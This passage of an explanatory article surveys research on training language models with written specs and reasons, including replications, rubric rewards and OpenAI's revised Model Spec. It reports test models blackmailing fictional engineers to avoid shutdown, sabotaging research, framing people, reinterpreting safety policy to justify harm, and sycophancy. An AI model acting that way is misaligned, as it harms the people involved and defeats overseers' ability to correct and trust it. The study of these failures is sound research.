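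The table shows how often the models misbehaved, in per cent.

| Model | Before this training | Fine-tuned on reasoned answers | Spec documents, then reasoned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68 | 48 | 5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54 | 14 | 7 |

Neither the documents nor the example answers alone came close to the result of using both. Models trained on the documents also did better with plain example answers than the baseline did with reasoned ones.

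The advantage shrinks with enough data, at least on one model. Li and colleagues varied the number of example answers from 1,250 to 80,000. At the upper end, Qwen3-32B almost never misbehaved, with or without the documents, as long as the answers included reasoning. The test was then too easy to show whether the documents still helped.

They also used the method to compare three specs that shared the same five rules. One only stated the rules, another explained the reasons for each, and the third added enough detailed sub-rules to match the explained version in length. Explanations and sub-rules both reduced misbehaviour, but explanations worked better against one failure, in which a model reinterprets its own safety policy to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with sub-rules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. Because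 sub-rules also helped, the comparison doesn't show that reasons can replace rules.

### Doing the right thing and explaining it

Anthropic has applied similar ideas to its commercial models. In earlier tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Teaching Claude Why* that the main cause was a gap in the training data, because nearly all of the safety training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools to act with. When the model acted as an agent, it apparently fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AI systems, including those in science fiction. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

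Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant could have pursued its goal unethically but never did. The scenarios were much like those in tests of whether the model would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. After the training, the average rate of misbehaviour across those tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

They then produced new answers to such scenarios with an extra instruction, which asked the model to think carefully about its role, act openly and leave final decisions to people. In one of these answers, the assistant called altering performance data a falsification of records, and proposed to object openly to the unfair measure that had tempted it. The researchers removed the instruction before training, so the model had to learn to answer this way unprompted. (Inoculation prompting, by contrast, keeps the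 instruction during training.)

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None of the data below | – | 22% |
| Correct behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Correct behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

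The assistant behaved correctly in every scenario transcript, so the difference between 15% and 3% must come from how it explained or carried out its choice. This is the study's best evidence that reasons matter. The comparison is imperfect because the extra instruction also called for openness and deference to people, and the answers may have demonstrated those qualities as well as explained them.

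The advice dataset is more surprising, because the user, rather than the assistant, faces the temptation. The user has a reasonable goal, could reach it by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and asks what to do. Kutasov and colleagues divided Claude's constitution (Anthropic's name for its model spec) into sections. For each section, they had Claude write a difficult situation, improve the prompt and draft an answer. Claude then reread the conversation alongside the section and rewrote the answer to fit that section as closely as possible.

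That last step accounted for most of the drop in misbehavior. Without it, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time, barely less than before training. Skipping only the step of improving the prompts raised the rate to just 2%. But rewriting can change the advice as well as the reasons for it, so the 19% doesn't show how much the reasons contributed.

### A near-zero score that misled

Training a model on scenarios like those in a test can produce an excellent score without preventing misbehaviour elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. In situations far from its training data, however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models, which were not trained on such scenarios. Anthropic had fixed the behaviour it was measuring but could no longer use that test to detect the wider problem. A random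 test split can mislead in the same way, because its test examples resemble the training examples.

In the experiments with Sonnet 4, training on the scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in a broader automated assessment. The model trained on advice did best on that assessment, although it was trained on at most about a tenth as much data. This makes the advice result more convincing than the 1% figure alone would make it.

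Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories that show AI characters behaving well and explain how they reach their decisions. In one experiment, training on a large collection of both cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The researchers don't know which features of the stories are necessary, and any stories about kind and ethical AI systems might work.

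The model also improved faster on the tests when the researchers added descriptions of tools to ordinary safety exercises, even though the user's requests stayed the same and the tools were never useful for the task. This part of the improvement had nothing to do with training on reasons. More varied training data apparently helped the model apply what it had learned when it acted as an agent.

### What outside researchers reproduced

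Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), working outside the large AI companies, checked these claims in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* and closely reproduced the agent results. In their tests of the models Li and colleagues had released, those trained on both documents and reasoned answers misbehaved 3% of the time for Qwen2.5 and 11% for Qwen3. The baseline's figures almost exactly matched those in the original study.

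The cheese result was less reliable. Documents praising America may make a model more pro-American whether or not it ever trains on cheese, so Baines and colleagues measured how much the two kinds of training added to each other's effect:

interaction = (both) − (cheese only) − (documents only) + (neither)

Suppose a model takes the pro-American side 40% of the time with neither kind of training, 45% with the cheese answers alone, 60% with the documents alone and 80% with both. The cheese answers add 5 points without the documents and 20 points after them. The difference, 15 points, is the interaction, and it shows that the documents have changed what the model learns from the cheese answers.

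Of twelve tests across six models and two values, six showed a clearly positive interaction, one was borderline, and five showed no clear effect. Llama, the model in the original experiment, showed a strong interaction for American values and none for affordability. Baines and colleagues had to rebuild parts of the method because not all the data and scoring code were public, so some of the inconsistency could come from differences in the setup.

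### A few contrary examples

Real training data contain mistakes, so Baines and colleagues replaced some of the good example answers in the agent experiment with answers that violated the spec. With 2% of the answers replaced, the misbehaviour rate of Qwen2.5 trained on the documents rose from 6% to 31%. Without the documents it reached 65%, so the documents still gave considerable protection. With 20% replaced, the rate for the model trained on the documents was 67%, about the same as before any of this training. Qwen3 was more resistant and reached a similar rate only when 80% of the answers violated the spec.

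The researchers also built their own setting, in which a model assigns trading voyages to crews in an invented world. One set of documents describes dispatchers who follow a charter. The charter requires a crew to have the necessary skills and not to have worked too often that week. It gives priority to the qualifying crew with the fewest voyages that year, and never mentions cost. Another set describes dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew to maximise profit. The researchers trained each model on one of the two sets, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both rules pick the same crew.

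When the rules later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if it had trained on the charter documents, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time if it had trained on the other documents. As in the cheese experiment, the documents determined which motive the model learned from ambiguous examples.

Then the researchers changed 164 of the 8,192 examples so that they contradicted the documents. The charter-trained model followed the charter only 13% of the time after this change, despite having trained on 190 million tokens of documents. The profit-trained model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

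Cross-entropy loss helps explain this. The other 8,028 examples fit both rules, so they favour neither. Like the honest reporter in the SmartVault, a model that always follows the charter can't match every answer. It can match only 98% of them, while a model that maximises profit can match them all and reach a lower loss. The documents provide only a starting preference for the charter, and training continually works against it.

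This would matter in a real project if a few annotators misread a policy in the same way. Their labels could be the only ones that distinguish the intended rule from another, and a model would learn from them even if everyone else's labels were correct. When the researchers used contrary examples in both directions, 10% for the charter and 10% for profit, both motives weakened.

Asking the model about its principles would not have revealed the change. After the 164 examples, the charter-trained model's answers still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before. In a related result, Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude gave different answers when asked what "Claude" thinks and what "you" think.

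### Rules the model has only read about

A written spec would be most useful if it could teach behaviour that no example shows. Seven of the charter's clauses can decide between crews, and Baines and colleagues left two of them out of the fine-tuning examples. The largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, followed these two clauses 53% of the time after training on the charter documents, compared with 19% after training on unrelated text. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. Both models followed the clauses shown in the examples almost perfectly, even without the documents.

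Many of the documents contained worked examples. When the researchers replaced the examples for the two missing clauses with general descriptions, the gains shrank further. Part of what the models learned from the documents therefore seems to have come from the examples rather than the stated rules.

A second invented setting gave a worse result. The researchers described a fictional programming language, Python 4, in which every line ends with two semicolons and a logical value can be true, false or "Perhaps". They demonstrated four of its unusual rules in fine-tuning and described four others only in the documents. As fine-tuning went on, the models used the demonstrated rules more and the others less.

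The effect of charter documents also depends on the kind of training that follows. They raised one model's rate of following the charter by 34% after supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, but by 8% after reinforcement learning without visible reasoning. When the model reasoned visibly, it often considered the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

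OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a similar loss. OpenAI trained a model about the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 documents about fictional AI systems that behave well, and another on documents about systems that behave badly. The documents affected answers to questions about similar scenarios, but most of that effect faded during training on mathematics, code and reasoning. On agentic tests, the two models did not differ significantly from each other or from a model trained on neither set.

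This doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's results, because OpenAI's documents were stories about AI systems rather than explanations of a model spec, and the later training included no safety exercises. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of their documents survived reinforcement learning, but their reinforcement learning was itself aimed at preventing harm. The benefit may last best when later training rewards the same behaviour.

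The charter and Python experiments are simple and invented, and most used only one training run for each condition. They show that documents can fail to teach a rule that isn't demonstrated, but not how often this happens with a carefully written constitution and a much stronger model.

### Labels and rewards from written principles

Developers can also use a written document to produce labels. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, an AI model compares two responses and chooses the one that better fits a written principle. A reward model then trains on these choices as it would on a human annotator's. People write the principles, and the AI model applies them to thousands of pairs.

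This removes annotators' fatigue and carelessness but not the basic weakness of a comparison, because the label still records only which response won. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, try to keep the reasons visible with a rubric, a list of separate things to score. They used a language model to turn Claude's constitution into 329 items, such as whether a response overstates its certainty or gives needlessly harsh feedback. For their experiments they kept 89 that varied enough to matter. The reward is a weighted sum of the scores:

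r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈₉s₈₉

where sᵢ is a response's score on item i and wᵢ is how much that item counts. To find starting weights, Gaebler and colleagues had a model rank responses with the constitution as a guide, then chose the weights that best predicted its rankings. They did this separately for three open models, Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS, each of which ranked and scored the responses used in its own training.

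The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy. Gemma was given this principle, yet its weight on sycophancy was positive, so its rankings favoured sycophantic responses when the other scores were equal. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Gemma also scored the responses for sycophancy, so its sycophancy scores may reflect some other attractive quality instead.

Developers using an ordinary reward model might never notice that it rewards sycophancy, but with a rubric they can see the weight and change it. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.5 and sycophancy a weight of 0.3. An honest response that scores 4 for accuracy and 0 for sycophancy gets 2.0, while a flattering one that scores 3 on both gets 2.4. If the developers change the sycophancy weight to −0.3, the flattering response drops to 0.6, while the honest one still gets 2.0.

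Gaebler and colleagues made such a correction and fine-tuned models on the responses that then scored highest. They tested the models by having them rate the same text after the user said they liked it and after the user said they disliked it. The gap between the two ratings narrowed in all three models. It also narrowed for written arguments, although the training data contained only poems and mathematical solutions.

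A rubric can also block a bias if it has no item for it. In one experiment, researchers added gender stereotypes to preference labels for job recommendations. Ordinary reward models passed the stereotypes on to the models trained with them, while rubric-based rewards passed on little. The rubric had an item for treating people differently by gender but none for which gender benefited, so the reward could not easily favour the stereotype. By the same logic, a rubric can't properly reward a good quality that its writers forgot to include.

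These experiments used mild optimisation. The researchers chose the best response from a fixed set and fine-tuned the model on it, which left little chance for the model to exploit errors in the scoring. Reinforcement learning would optimise the score much harder and could amplify the effects of anything the rubric leaves out, as it did when a penalty for length made a model more overconfident.

### OpenAI's revised Model Spec

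On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) had consisted mostly of direct instructions to the model. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company made the change because models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The revision also drops much of the detailed style guidance and adds advice on using context, such as earlier conversations, to understand what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

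OpenAI has therefore made intent the foundation of its Model Spec. According to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), current models do not yet fully meet the new Spec, and OpenAI is exploring new training methods to help them learn its principles.

The revision also warns of the danger that a model asked to look beyond its instructions "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). If a user asks for help sending an angry email, the model may point out that they might regret it, but it should not treat that prediction as the user's decision not to send it. The Spec applies the same approach to instructions from developers and OpenAI.

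Mowshowitz thinks the new Spec is similar in practice to the old one, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. If the complaint is fair, those examples have the same weakness as the cheese preferences. Several readings of a principle would give the same answer in an easy case, so the example can't show which reading OpenAI intended.

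### What the document leaves open

Written reasons move part of the problem of intent into the document. Suppose the inbox company writes that an email is urgent "if a delay could harm the customer". That covers the warm battery case, which nobody had thought to label. But if three of the company's ten annotators consider billing complaints urgent and the other seven don't, they may disagree about whether losing money counts as harm. The company can settle that question in the document or, perhaps without noticing it, leave it to whoever applies the rule.

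A document can also list two aims without showing how to trade one off against the other. Gaebler and colleagues found that a larger weight on helpfulness made models both more helpful and more harmful. The constitution's text did not determine the right balance, so someone had to choose the weight. Other people can read that number and argue about it, which is an advantage over preference labels.

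Even developers with a detailed spec add judgements about particular cases. When OpenAI checks its models against the Model Spec, it gives the grading model a short note for each prompt on what counts as compliance. If a user asks for only a haiku, for example, anything beyond a single haiku fails under the note. OpenAI writes that the Spec should be enough in theory, but the notes make grading more accurate in practice. People write or check these notes, so they work much like labels that come with a reason.

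Much of the favourable evidence comes from developers testing their own methods. Anthropic staff and participants in its fellowship programme developed and tested the training on spec documents, and in *Teaching Claude Why*, Claude also wrote most of the training data. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's researchers report that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved results on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training data. Both companies have also published unfavourable results, such as Sonnet 4.5's misleading score and the effects that faded in OpenAI's experiment. As outside researchers, Baines and colleagues had to rely on public descriptions of the training. They expect that the leading companies have more effective methods, which they could not test.
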